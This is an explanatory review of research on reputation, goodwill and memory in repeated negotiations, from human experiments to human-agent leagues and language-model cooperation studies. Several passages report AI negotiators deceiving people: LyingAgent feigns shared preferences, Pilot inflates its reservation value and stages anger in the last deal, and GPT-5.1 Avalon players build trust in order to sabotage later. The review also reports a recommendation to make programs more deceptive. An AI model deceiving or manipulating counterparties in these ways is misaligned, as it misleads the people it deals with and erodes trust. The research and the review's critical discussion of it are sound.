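A negotiator's reputation can also make a negotiation worse. In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) randomly paired fairly inexperienced negotiators with more experienced ones and had them negotiate by email. The researchers told half of the novices that their counterpart was an expert at claiming value, a reputation they had made up.

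Novices who heard that their experienced counterpart had a reputation for toughness judged that person's intentions more harshly. They used more tactics for claiming value and fewer for creating it, and these pairs reached lower joint gains. The experienced negotiators normally got more for themselves than their partners did, but they lost that advantage when they had this reputation.

Because the researchers assigned the reputation at random, it must have caused the difference. The experiment covered only first meetings between strangers, so it doesn't show what happens when a negotiator has actually been tough with the same partner before. A real history might do more damage because the partner has suffered from it personally, or less because the partner may have learned which threats are serious.

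A supplier that has heard the clinics are ruthless may hide how much it wants early payment, for fear that they will demand a lot in return. The clinics could then miss the chance to trade fast payment for fast delivery.

A new delegate would face the same suspicion without knowing why, unless its mandate described what had happened in earlier deals. A tough reputation can therefore keep hurting a principal that has no memory of how the reputation arose.

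### How people feel after a deal

Two negotiators can sign the same contract and feel very differently about it. In *What do People Value when they Negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu asked students, members of the public and people who negotiate for a living what mattered to them in a negotiation. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation theorists sorted into four groups: feelings about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship. The researchers call these feelings subjective value and developed a questionnaire to measure it.

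Suppose the clinics' buyer agrees to $4.50 a box with fast delivery and fast payment. The buyer may think the price was fair and the supplier listened, or may later hear that another hospital pays $4.40 and feel foolish. The contract's score is the same either way, but the buyer may approach the next session differently.

In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) studied a negotiation in two rounds. People who felt better about the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart. This remained true when the researchers controlled for the economic results of the first round.

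The researchers measured these feelings rather than assigning them, so the result is a correlation. Good feelings may make people more open about their priorities, which would help them find trades. But a person who is confident and easy to talk to may both enjoy the first round and do well in the second, without one causing the other. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change how people feel about a first deal while keeping its terms the same.

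Feelings also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, but their economic results did not. A pleasant process may therefore do more to win a supplier the next order than a small discount. This should worry the customer's principal, because a human buyer who goes by such feelings may keep returning to an agreeable supplier with poor terms when a less pleasant one offers good terms.

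The same pattern appeared over a longer period in a study of job offers. In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) surveyed people about the negotiation that preceded their job and surveyed them again a year later. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and work and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these, including satisfaction with pay.

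This too is only a correlation. An employer that treats people well in a job interview probably also treats them well at work, so a pleasant negotiation may simply have been an early sign of a good workplace. Cheerful people may also give higher scores on both surveys. The study does show that the terms of a contract can be a poor guide to how the other side will feel about it a year later.

A negotiator that kept only prices and terms would miss all of this. The clinics' file might show that the supplier accepted $4.20 in March but not that its sales manager felt cornered. A sensible note for the June session would include both, although one side can only guess at the other's feelings and may guess wrong.

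### When a shared past gets in the way

People who have dealt with each other before can also have more to argue about. In an experiment described by Carnegie Mellon University, pairs answered trivia questions and earned money for their combined score. Some pairs split the first earnings equally, while in others the person with more correct answers received everything. All the pairs then answered more questions and had to negotiate how to divide the new earnings.

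Pairs with the unequal history failed to agree about three times as often. The rules had decided the first split, so neither person had treated the other badly. One likely explanation is that the person who had received nothing could feel owed a larger share this time, while the person who had received everything could see a precedent for rewarding the better score.

Favours can cause similar disputes. *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* points out that people often trade favours over time without discussing the terms. The clinics may regard last winter's rush delivery as ordinary good service, while the supplier thinks they owe it a favour in return. Both sides remember the delivery but never agreed on what it was worth, so a better memory would not settle the matter unless they had also said what they expected in return.

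If both sides sent delegates that knew nothing of the past, the delegates would have no old grievance to argue over. But the principals would still remember it, and a resentful principal can set a higher minimum price in the delegate's mandate. Using delegates with no memory therefore helps most when the principal is willing to let the grievance go.

The results of the married couples in Neale and McGinn's role-play suggest that a close relationship can also hurt a negotiation. Up to a point, trust makes it easier for people to say what they want. Beyond that, they may avoid pressing for a better arrangement because they don't want an argument, or may assume they already know what the other person would say.

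Suppose the clinics' buyer and the supplier's sales manager have become good friends. To keep things pleasant, they split the difference on every issue. Both are satisfied with the deal, so they have no reason to look for a better one, and they renew the same terms next quarter. They never find out that trading fast delivery for fast payment would raise each side's utility from 0.5 to 0.65. Over eight quarters, each principal loses almost as much utility as two contracts at the better terms would provide.

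A newcomer might find a beneficial trade that long-time partners have missed. In experiments reported in *The Influence of Experience on Negotiation Performance*, people who had learned to make beneficial trades between issues in one task could apply the skill in different negotiations. That kind of experience doesn't depend on knowing the partner. A buyer who has practised on other contracts could ask a new supplier which issue matters most to it, a question long-time partners may not have asked each other for years.

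## Whether people return favours to a machine

The buyers and sellers in Zurich knew they were trading with other people. A person may feel no obligation to a program, even if it offered generous terms last time. If so, an AI negotiator could use information from earlier deals but could not rely on goodwill from them.

### Asking for a favour

In *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2015) tested a technique that business students learn as "favors and ledgers". A negotiator asks the counterpart to accept a bad deal now and promises to make up for it later. Both sides keep an informal tally of who owes what.

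The aim is what the researchers call Pareto efficiency over time, meaning that the totals from a whole series of deals are Pareto optimal, not just each deal on its own. Two lopsided deals can together leave both sides better off, as with the rush delivery and early payment in the glove example.

The experiment used Colored Trails, a computer game in which players spend coloured chips to move across a board and score more the closer they get to a goal. The participants were US residents recruited online, and they knew they were dealing with a computer program. Each played five deals. In each of the first four, the program made one offer, which the person could accept or refuse. This table shows the points at stake in the first two deals when the program was generous. The third and fourth deals repeated the first two.

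| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Deal 1: person accepts | 1 | 32 |
| Deal 1: person refuses | 2 | 8 |
| Deal 2: person accepts | 32 | 1 |
| Deal 2: person refuses | 8 | 2 |

If the person accepts the first offer, they lose 1 point and the program gains 24. In the second deal, the program gives up 1 point and the person gains 24. If the person accepts both offers, each side ends up with 33 points, compared with 10 each if the person refuses both. Granting these favours means giving up much less than in the glove example.

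The researchers built four versions of the program:

| | Generous in deals 2 and 4 | Stingy in deals 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for favours in deals 1 and 3 | Favour-seeking | Betraying |
| Never mentioned favours | Cooperative | Competitive |

The two versions that asked for favours sent a chat message calling the goal important and promising, "I'll really owe you one." The stingy versions then offered the person only 4 points in the second deal, though the person would get 8 by refusing.

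Of the 167 participants who passed the attention checks, 73 accepted the first offer. Among those 73, the language of favours made people more likely to accept both offers in the second pair of deals when the offers were generous. People who had granted the first favour and got nothing back were less likely to accept the third offer. Refusing it was an easy way to punish the program, since it gained them a point and took 24 from the program.

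In the fifth deal, the person made the offer and the program accepted whatever it was. People who had heard requests for favours found deals worth 25.03 points on average, compared with 22.19 for the others, out of a possible 32 for the two sides combined. The requests helped even when the program had never returned a favour. Mell and colleagues suggest that the requests drew people's attention to possible trade-offs.

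People kept about 1.8 of the 2.8 points of extra value for themselves. The two generous versions of the program received more in the fifth deal than the two stingy ones, whether or not they had asked for favours.

This is the experiment's best evidence of goodwill towards a machine. The researchers had told everyone there would be five deals, so people who treated a generous program well in the last one had no later deal to protect. But they didn't know the program would accept any offer, so some may have offered more to avoid a refusal.

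A delegate with no memory of earlier deals could still get people to look harder for trades by asking for a favour. Returning the favour requires some memory, but the favour-seeking program needed to record only whether the person had accepted its last request.

### Points and popularity

In 2017, ANAC added a league in which programs bargain with people. The two sides used a web platform called IAGO to exchange offers, ready-made messages, statements about their preferences and emojis. Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018) report in *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* that each of six programs negotiated once, for ten minutes, with each of about 25 people. Afterwards, people said how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked their opponent and whether they would negotiate with it again. The researchers combined the three answers into a likeability score.

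People liked the organisers' baseline program best. It made fair offers and showed only positive emotions, but other programs scored more points. LyingAgent, which pretended to want the same items as the person, came first, with 9.64 points more than the baseline. Agent Cena, which used tough statements and displays of anger, beat the baseline by 6.86 points.

A program loses nothing by being disliked in a single deal. Mell and colleagues noted that people seldom choose to go back to a negotiator they dislike, so a disliked program should be at a disadvantage when the two sides meet again.

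### Three deals with the same person

The 2018 league tested this by having each person negotiate three times with only one program, for seven minutes each time. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. Research teams submitted ten programs, and the organisers tested each one, along with the baseline, on about 25 people recruited online.

Each deal covered 14 items in four groups. Both sides valued the same group of six items most, but they valued two groups of three differently, so they could trade one for the other. Each side had a guaranteed minimum score if they failed to agree. People received a fixed payment plus lottery tickets for good results.

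People rated the program's likeability after every deal, but the organisers gave prizes only for total points. They reasoned that a program that offended people in the first deal would score worse in the next two, so its total would already reflect any practical benefit of being liked.

Equalist, from a team at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, won with an average of 89.72 points. The baseline scored 72.82 and the mean was 76.96. Equalist planned to offer the person a very good first deal, ask for an equally good second deal for itself in return, and then bargain hard in the third. The table compares its results with those of Emma, the lowest scorer. Each third-deal figure is the program's total minus its first two scores.

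| | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalist | 24.5 | 36.1 | 29.1 |
| Emma | 25.4 | 20.5 | 22.5 |
| Average of all programs | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.9 |

Emma started slightly better than Equalist and then lost ground. It based its early counter-offers on the number of items, not their value, and didn't try to trade favours.

Glinda, a program designed entirely to be likeable, had the highest likeability total, 17.7 out of 21 compared with an average of 14.4, but it earned fewer points than Equalist.

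### Why people resent some losses more than others

The 240 participants liked a program less the further ahead of them it finished, and liked it more when the two sides had found deals with a high joint value. A large lead made the program less popular only when joint value was high.

Mell and colleagues are inconsistent about what happened when joint value was low. In the results section, they report that programs with a larger lead were more popular, but in the discussion they report no correlation. Either way, people seem to have been less bothered by losing when they had not found the good trades.

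The researchers suggest two explanations. People who miss a trade may not realise how badly they are doing, so they don't blame the program. Or they may care less about fairness when there is no extra value to share. If the clinics and the supplier agree to exchange fast delivery for fast payment, and the clinics then demand nearly all of the gain, the supplier knows that it helped create that gain and got little of it.

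Finding good trades raises the total, but a negotiator who claims most of the gain makes the other side resentful. Mell and colleagues argue that Equalist avoided this problem. Each of its deals was lopsided and created little joint value, but the first favoured the person, which made the second look like fair repayment. Its large lead did not appear to make people like it less.

### Goodwill or a bad bargain

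People gave Equalist far more in the second deal than they gave the average program, although the favour they were repaying was small. Equalist scored only 0.3 points below average in its "generous" first deal, then 9.4 points above average in the second. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understand they owe something but have trouble keeping track of how much.

Some of Equalist's success may also have come from ordinary toughness. It scored 29.1 in the third deal, when it had no favour left to collect. If it had scored that much in every deal, its total would have been 87.4, only 2.3 less than it actually scored. But people may have accepted its toughness in the third deal only because they still felt goodwill towards it. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have had to test a version of Equalist that bargained hard from the start.

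The league also suited a program that planned to turn tough at the end, because the program's designers knew that the third deal was the last and that no participant could warn the next one. The clinics have no final deal. If they were generous to the glove supplier in spring, collected the favours owed in summer and bargained hard in autumn, they would still face the same sales team in winter.

Another test of whether the exchange was good for both sides is whether it created value. Suppose the six items that both sides wanted most were each worth 4 points to either side in every deal. If the person takes all six in the first deal and the program takes all six in the second, each gets 24 points, the same as if they had split the items three and three both times. Taking turns creates value only when a favour is worth more to the side that receives it than the other side loses by granting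 it, as in the Colored Trails experiment. If the league's deals lacked such differences, whatever Equalist gained beyond an even exchange came out of the person's score.

Equalist built some relationship capital in the first deal, because people then owed it a favour. It later got back more than it had given, which looks more like exploiting a vague debt than earning a return on trust. A fourth deal would have shown whether people still wanted to cooperate. Mell and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and note that the strategy did not work on everyone.

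Personality may explain some of these differences. Research at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies found that Machiavellian people, who readily manipulate others, tend to punish poor offers. It also found that cooperation brings a significant benefit in repeated games, but only after enough interaction. Three deals may be too few for a program to gain that benefit. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2020) later studied favours of different sizes in *Varied Magnitude Favor Exchange in Human-Agent Negotiation*.

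### Pilot, the 2020 winner

The league kept the three-deal format in 2020, and a program called Pilot won. In *Pilot*, Chawla and Lucas (2020) explain how they designed it to score well while remaining friendly. By then the organisers' baseline program also traded favours, but Chawla and Lucas saw two weaknesses in its approach. It asked for a favour early in the negotiation, when a selfish person might refuse, and if the person agreed, it claimed only one valuable item.

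Pilot first encourages the person to share some preferences. It sends messages about building value together and reminds the person that their joint decisions determine how much both earn. It asks for a favour only after this. If the person agrees, Pilot already has enough information to propose a complete deal that greatly benefits itself. When Pilot repays the favour, it starts from a reasonable offer and concedes three more items.

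The program does not lie about its preferences, but if the person asks for its reservation value, it gives a figure 1.5 times the true one. In the glove example, a program like Pilot would claim that the wholesaler's terms were worth 0.675 to the clinics instead of 0.45. With fast delivery and fast payment, the clinics' price limit would then appear to be $4.45 instead of $4.90. A supplier that later saw them pay $4.60 on the same terms would have reason to doubt the next such claim.

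Pilot also shows moderate emotions in the first two deals, to keep the relationship healthy, and then responds to rejected offers with anger in the third and last, because there is evidence that anger can win concessions. Like Equalist, it takes advantage of knowing when the relationship will end. Chawla and Lucas don't give separate results for Pilot's tactics, so its win could be due as much to the false reservation value as to the favours.

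### Recent leagues between people and programs

ANAC stopped using IAGO after 2022. In 2025 it ran a pilot on a new platform at an AI conference in Montreal, where attendees competed for a share of $1,000. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) lists 27 participants and 1,452 sessions of up to five minutes each. The two winners played 177 and 203 sessions. The top five each played more than 100, and nobody else played more than 76.

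These people had many chances to learn how the programs bargained. But the scoring favoured repeated attempts, because it counted only a frequent player's three best results in each type of scenario. Someone who ruined a deal by holding out lost nothing, as the bad result would drop out of the average. This gave people little reason to build goodwill and may help explain why fewer than half of the sessions in each type of scenario ended in agreement.

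The 2026 league invited teams to submit programs that could chat freely with people. In an early version of ANAC's *Call for Submissions*, the organisers again planned to count each person's best sessions, so that people could practise without a penalty. The later version set out two rounds. The programs first negotiated with language models that simulated people with different personalities, and the organisers then tested selected programs on human participants. They ranked the programs by the utility achieved and used questionnaires to find out what people thought of them.

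The organisers don't specify in either version whether a person meets the same program twice. Their guide for entrants, ANAC's *HAN 2026 Template Documentation*, explains how to give a program the history of offers in a negotiation but doesn't describe a way to save information for a later one. In a rematch, probably only the person would remember the first negotiation. Entrants who used a language model all had to use the same small one, so the league tested their instructions and tactics more than the abilities of the latest AI systems.

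The league ended in August 2026 with separate awards for how much the programs gained and what people thought of them, according to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026). The public leaderboard on the same page comes from one of several online tournaments that gave entrants feedback during the season. Rankings in these tournaments were unstable. In ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results*, the program hagent came 19th, although it had come first in another round. Each program negotiated only 24 times per round, so chance probably had a large effect.

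The 2018 and 2020 leagues remain more informative about goodwill than the newer ones because they involved three deals against the same person and a score for the whole series.

### When people return bad treatment

When people instruct a program to bargain for them, they also remember how an earlier negotiation went. Previous research had suggested that people tend to be fairer when they negotiate through an artificial representative than when they negotiate themselves. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) questioned this in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, which reports three studies.

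The researchers developed a questionnaire to measure how far people endorse manipulative tactics. According to USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020), the behaviours they examined included aggressive pressure, outright lies, withholding information and feigned anger, as well as attempts to build rapport or win sympathy.

The first study compared people with different amounts of negotiating experience and looked at whether using a representative mattered. The second examined how negative their experience had been. These comparisons can't show that bad experiences cause deception, because people who are willing to deceive may also get into more unpleasant negotiations. To address this, the researchers had people in the third study negotiate with programs designed to give them a particular kind of bad experience. Participants' endorsement of deception changed as predicted.

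In a digest of the research, Emma Young quotes the researchers' conclusion that meeting tough negotiators is enough to make people "forsake their qualms and embrace deception". Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) had suggested in *Welcome to the Real World* that people's norms about such tactics may change once they have real negotiating experience. The effect on real negotiations may be smaller, though, because endorsing a lie on a questionnaire is easier than telling one to a supplier.

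Tough negotiating can provoke later retaliation, which a program's score does not include. If the clinics' program treats the supplier's sales manager harshly in autumn, the manager may tell the supplier's own program to lie in winter. Replacing the supplier's program with a new one would not prevent this, because the manager would still write its instructions.

The researchers instead recommend that designers make programs more deceptive in response to a tough negotiation, Young reports, because users might otherwise be dissatisfied and refuse to adopt them. That may please the person giving the instructions, but two parties that both follow the advice can end up exaggerating to each other in every deal. It may not suit the principal either, since a purchasing manager still angry about the last session might authorise lies that the clinics, which need the supplier for years, would never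 approve.

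## Language models that remember earlier rounds

The programs that bargained with people mostly followed rules their designers had written, including rules for when to ask for a favour and when to repay it. A company that wants an AI negotiator today would more likely use a large language model. Such a model usually gets its memory as text. Before it makes an offer, the software adds notes or transcripts from earlier deals to its instructions, and the model has to work out what those records mean for the present deal.

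### Longer records and less cooperation

In theory, memory supports honesty because it lets each side punish the other's dishonesty. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* with seven language models. Copies of the same model played a game with each other for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the copies could see, from none to 80.

The researchers had the models play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games with fixed payoffs. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one who names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense. The researchers asked the models to maximise their long-term reward and told them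 that another round would very probably follow.

The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, in percent.

| Model and game | No visible rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1 | 51 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

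Without history, most models rarely cooperated in the public goods and trust games. Seeing two earlier rounds greatly increased cooperation in most cases. Longer histories then lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while it stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten.

Tit-for-tat requires only the partner's last move, so a memory of two rounds is more than enough. Remembering more rounds mainly gives a model more old defections to react to. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection leads the other side to retaliate, and that trust is then harder to rebuild because both moves stay in memory for many rounds.

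The clinics and their glove supplier would need 20 years to complete 80 quarterly deals, but the decline often began much sooner. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92% to 23% as the number of visible rounds rose from two to ten, and ten quarterly deals take two and a half years. All seven models were open-weight and well behind the best available in 2026, so a stronger model might behave differently. Greater size alone did not prevent the decline. GPT-OSS-120B almost stopped cooperating in the public goods game, while the smaller Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated.

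### What changed in the models' reasoning

The researchers counted words in the reasoning that the models wrote before each move. Words of suspicion, such as "betray" and "risk", were about as common with 80 visible rounds as with two. Words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. With 80 visible rounds, the models scored 0.50 on a measure of forward-looking language where cooperation survived and 0.34 where it declined. The models seem to have considered future gains less, without becoming more suspicious.

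Word counts can't show whether the wording or the behavior changed first, because a model already set to defect would be unlikely to write about trust. The researchers therefore trained one model, Mistral-7B, on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in two games it had not trained on, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma results were less reliable, since between 12% and 25% of runs still collapsed into defection at some history lengths.

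The researchers chose the training examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the move that followed, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Because the model played against copies of itself, the experiment doesn't show whether it weighs the future or trusts everybody. If it trusts everybody, a supplier that exaggerates could exploit it.

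The researchers also tested whether the length of the record or its content had reduced cooperation. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds in which both sides had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, but it recovered less when more of the real rounds were left in place. The old defections had therefore caused much of the drop in cooperation, which the length of the record alone could not explain. The clinics could not safely use invented records, because these would also hide a supplier's real dishonesty.

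The researchers also paired a player that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. The player with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout-17B in the trust game. The player with the shorter memory kept trying to cooperate with a partner that often didn't reciprocate. Its short memory made it more forgiving but also easier to exploit. The clinics run the same risk if they reset their delegate while the supplier keeps its records.

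Writing out their reasoning often made the models less cooperative. Llama-3.3-70B's largest drop came in a game where, with 80 rounds visible, it cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its move and 6.9% when it reasoned first. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. Leaving out the reasoning would be a poor solution for a negotiator that has to weigh several issues at once.

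### When partners change

Memory is one way to get selfish players to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with others in the same four kinds of game. They used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told each to maximise its own points.

Under repetition, a model kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, it got a random new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. Under mediation, it could let a third party choose its move using rules everyone knew in advance. Under contracts, the players could agree beforehand on payments that depended on what each did.

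The payoffs below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single round with no support | 0.07 |
| New partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 0.23 |
| New partners, with their own records only | 0.32 |
| The same partner every round | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Repetition worked much less well when partners changed, even though the models could look up a new partner's past behavior. People in the laboratory experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels also trusted a continuing partner more than a stranger with a public record. But the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, and extra information about a partner's past partners lowered the average further. The averages cover only four games, and results varied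 widely between games, so small differences in the table mean little.

Weaker models caused much of the shortfall. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the models that scored best, the average payoff under repetition rose to 0.99. They also found that showing the models two or four past rounds instead of three made little difference under repetition, but they did not test histories as long as the most harmful ones in *The Memory Curse*.

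A contract works by changing the payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must give its partner 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 point instead of 3, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 2 points instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting too. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and neither needs to remember earlier rounds.

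The clinics could use such a clause for late deliveries, but they would still need memory to stop the supplier from exaggerating its priorities, because nobody else can see what those priorities are.

### Reputations among models

Reputation worked far better in an experiment that let language-model agents choose whom to deal with. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents met in pairs. After each encounter, an agent described its partner in words and scored it from −1 to 1. The agent could also share its opinion as gossip and decide whether to stay in contact with that partner.

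In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents ended up cooperating 93% of the time, compared with 9% for agents without the system. Removing only the gossip lowered the rate to 90%, so the agents' own experience of each other accounted for most of the increase.

Ren and colleagues' results may differ from those of *CoopEval* partly because their agents could choose partners, while the models in *CoopEval* had to play whomever they drew. Ren and colleagues' agents could avoid partners that had cheated them, and cooperative agents formed clusters. Some agents were also given a preference for the common good at the start, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) points out that the result depends on this. The result applies best to a buyer that has other suppliers.

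Models can also form reputations without being asked to score one another. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied 188 games of Avalon, in which a good team tries to complete missions while a secret evil team sabotages them. In the longest series, five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games under fixed names, with new random roles each time. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes on the other players that they could read in later games.

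The players cited earlier games 105 times in their discussions. In the last 30 games, the two players with the most favourable notes got 46% more places on missions than the two with the fewest. But all five players were the same model, so there were few lasting differences between them to discover. The notes described the player named Alice as "straightforward" 28 times after games on the good team and once after games on the evil team. A good reputation may therefore have reflected little more than luck in which roles a player was given. A negotiator could similarly misjudge a supplier by reading too much into two late deliveries.

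One player warned that relying on past games "can be a trap". Evil players sometimes completed early missions to gain trust before sabotaging later ones. They did so in 9 of 12 games (75%) when they had a medium or high allowance for reasoning, compared with 36% of a larger set of games when they had a low one. Twelve games is a small sample, but the result suggests that a capable model may build a good record in order to exploit it.

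### The same five parties in twenty negotiations

Most of these games give each player a few moves with fixed payoffs. In a negotiation over several issues, the parties also have to find terms that suit them. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to such a negotiation.

Five language-model agents represented organisations such as a company, a ministry and a local community. They negotiated over a project with five issues and four options for each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. A deal needed four of the five votes. Each agent had private preferences and a minimum it would accept, and one of them secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same five parties met for 20 negotiations, with a new project and new preferences each time.

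The agents could not keep transcripts. Some of them kept only a trust score for each of the other parties, from 0 to 1. In two of the three scoring methods, an agent updated its scores after every negotiation like this:

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × latest judgement

Trust starts at 0.5. If an agent rates another party's conduct at 0.2 twice in a row, its trust falls to 0.41 and then to 0.35. One bad negotiation therefore does limited damage to trust, which should reduce the risk of endless retaliation.

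Some agents received only their scores, while others also received guidance on how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal when the agents chose their own criteria for trust. One of the four honest agents was a hard bargainer, and the others were more willing to settle.

| What the agents had | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
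| No trust scores | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| Random scores and guidance | 55.5 | 33.5 |
| Real scores without guidance | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| Real scores and guidance | 68.5 | 52.5 |

The agents were good at identifying the saboteur. In the harder version of the experiment, which had two hard bargainers, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments by the fifth negotiation. But scores without guidance never raised the agreement rate by a statistically significant amount. With guidance, the rate rose by 23 points for Grok-4.1-Fast and 16 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. In the harder version, it rose by 12 points for Grok and did not rise for Gemini.

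The researchers gave scores formed by unguided Grok agents to agents that had guidance, to test whether guidance improved the scores or the way agents used them. In the version with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the scoring method. The unguided agents had already known whom to trust but had made little use of that knowledge. Without guidance, hard bargainers kept rejecting offers that were better for them than no deal, even from parties they trusted.

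Because preferences changed each time, the scores could record only how the parties behaved. The clinics would also want to remember that their supplier cares about early payment, but this experiment doesn't test the value of remembering preferences. Sarker and colleagues gave the scores to either all the honest agents or none, so the results don't show what one party gains by remembering when the others forget.

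*EvolveMAS* (2026) describes a similar test with the same six parties in every session. Letting agents reuse knowledge from earlier sessions raised the share of unanimous agreements from 24% to 46%. A separate program that tracked positions during the current session helped more, raising the share to 74% on its own and to 86% when combined with the earlier knowledge.

### Learning one supplier's price

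In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash bargain over a single price as buyer and seller for 20 episodes, with both able to see the earlier episodes. In most cases, a model did about as well in the last five episodes as in the first five. A record should help each side estimate how far the other will go, but one side's gain on price is the other's loss, so both may have learned and the effects cancelled out.

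The researchers then gave one side a second model that studied the earlier episodes and learned to imitate the opponent. The negotiator drafted several moves, simulated the rest of the negotiation against this imitation for each one, and chose the move with the best result. This significantly improved its performance over repeated negotiations.

*E-Commerce Bench* simulates a year of retail in which suppliers set prices by fixed rules, so learning by the suppliers could not mask learning by the model buying from them. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Of 18 models, 16 showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on, even though each could keep notes on what it had paid. The strongest learner was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the same Alibaba team that built the benchmark.

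The simulation did not include buyers without notes, so it can't show how much the notes were worth. A buyer may have failed to write down a price, failed to look it up or failed to press for a better one.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Single-deal experiments suggest that models often have trouble with the last of these steps. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language models what their counterpart cared about in a negotiation over several issues. The models understood this early and accurately, but that understanding did not reliably get them better deals. They often gave the counterpart something it valued without asking for something they valued in return. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

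A model with this weakness that is buying gloves for the clinics might read in its notes that the supplier wants early payment and immediately offer to pay after 10 days, without asking for 2-day delivery in return. The note would then help the supplier more than the clinics. When the models had to state such trades before each offer, their individual moves looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

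*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a simulated counterpart. The strongest models almost always reached agreement when a deal was possible, but they differed in how much of the available gain they won. A model can lose track of the current negotiation. In one case in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a model accepted another's proposal, but the model that had made the proposal then worked out its position again from scratch, without referring to its own offer.

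### A live test on 600 deals

The length and content of the record also matter. In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which follows language models through a series of social encounters, GPT-4o did best with memory summaries of about 300 words. It did worse with summaries of 50 or 1,000 words, and also when information about the other party was left out.

In *STARK*, Jain, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate memory in real negotiations at Amazon. Their system keeps a log of past events and a separate list of lessons, such as a supplier's constraints or a tactic that worked. It ranks lessons by how many past episodes support them and how often acting on them succeeded. Human account managers negotiate, advised by a language model that can draw on this memory.

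For eight weeks, 40 managers each negotiated with five suppliers. Every supplier took part in three otherwise identical deals in random order, one with the assistant's full memory, one with only that manager's own history, and one with no memory. All 600 deals closed. The table shows the savings compared with deals without memory.

| | Fewer rounds | Less time |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory, all managers | 18% | 15% |
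| Own history only, all managers | 11% | 9% |
| Full memory, new managers | 24% | 19% |
| Full memory, experienced managers | 13% | 11% |

With full memory, the share of deals that met or beat the manager's target also rose by nine percentage points. New managers benefited most, and most of their gain came from lessons learned by colleagues. When memory was limited to each manager's own history, the reduction in rounds for new managers shrank from 24% to about 9%, while it hardly changed for experienced managers. A buyer can therefore benefit from what its organisation knows about a supplier even if the negotiator has never met that supplier.

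The suppliers kept their own memories throughout, so this test comes close to the choice a principal faces when it can reset only its own side's memory. But the managers still remembered earlier deals when the assistant's memory was off, which may have made the benefit of memory look smaller than it would be for a fully automated negotiator. The figures are also better evidence about speed than about the terms, because the managers set their own targets.

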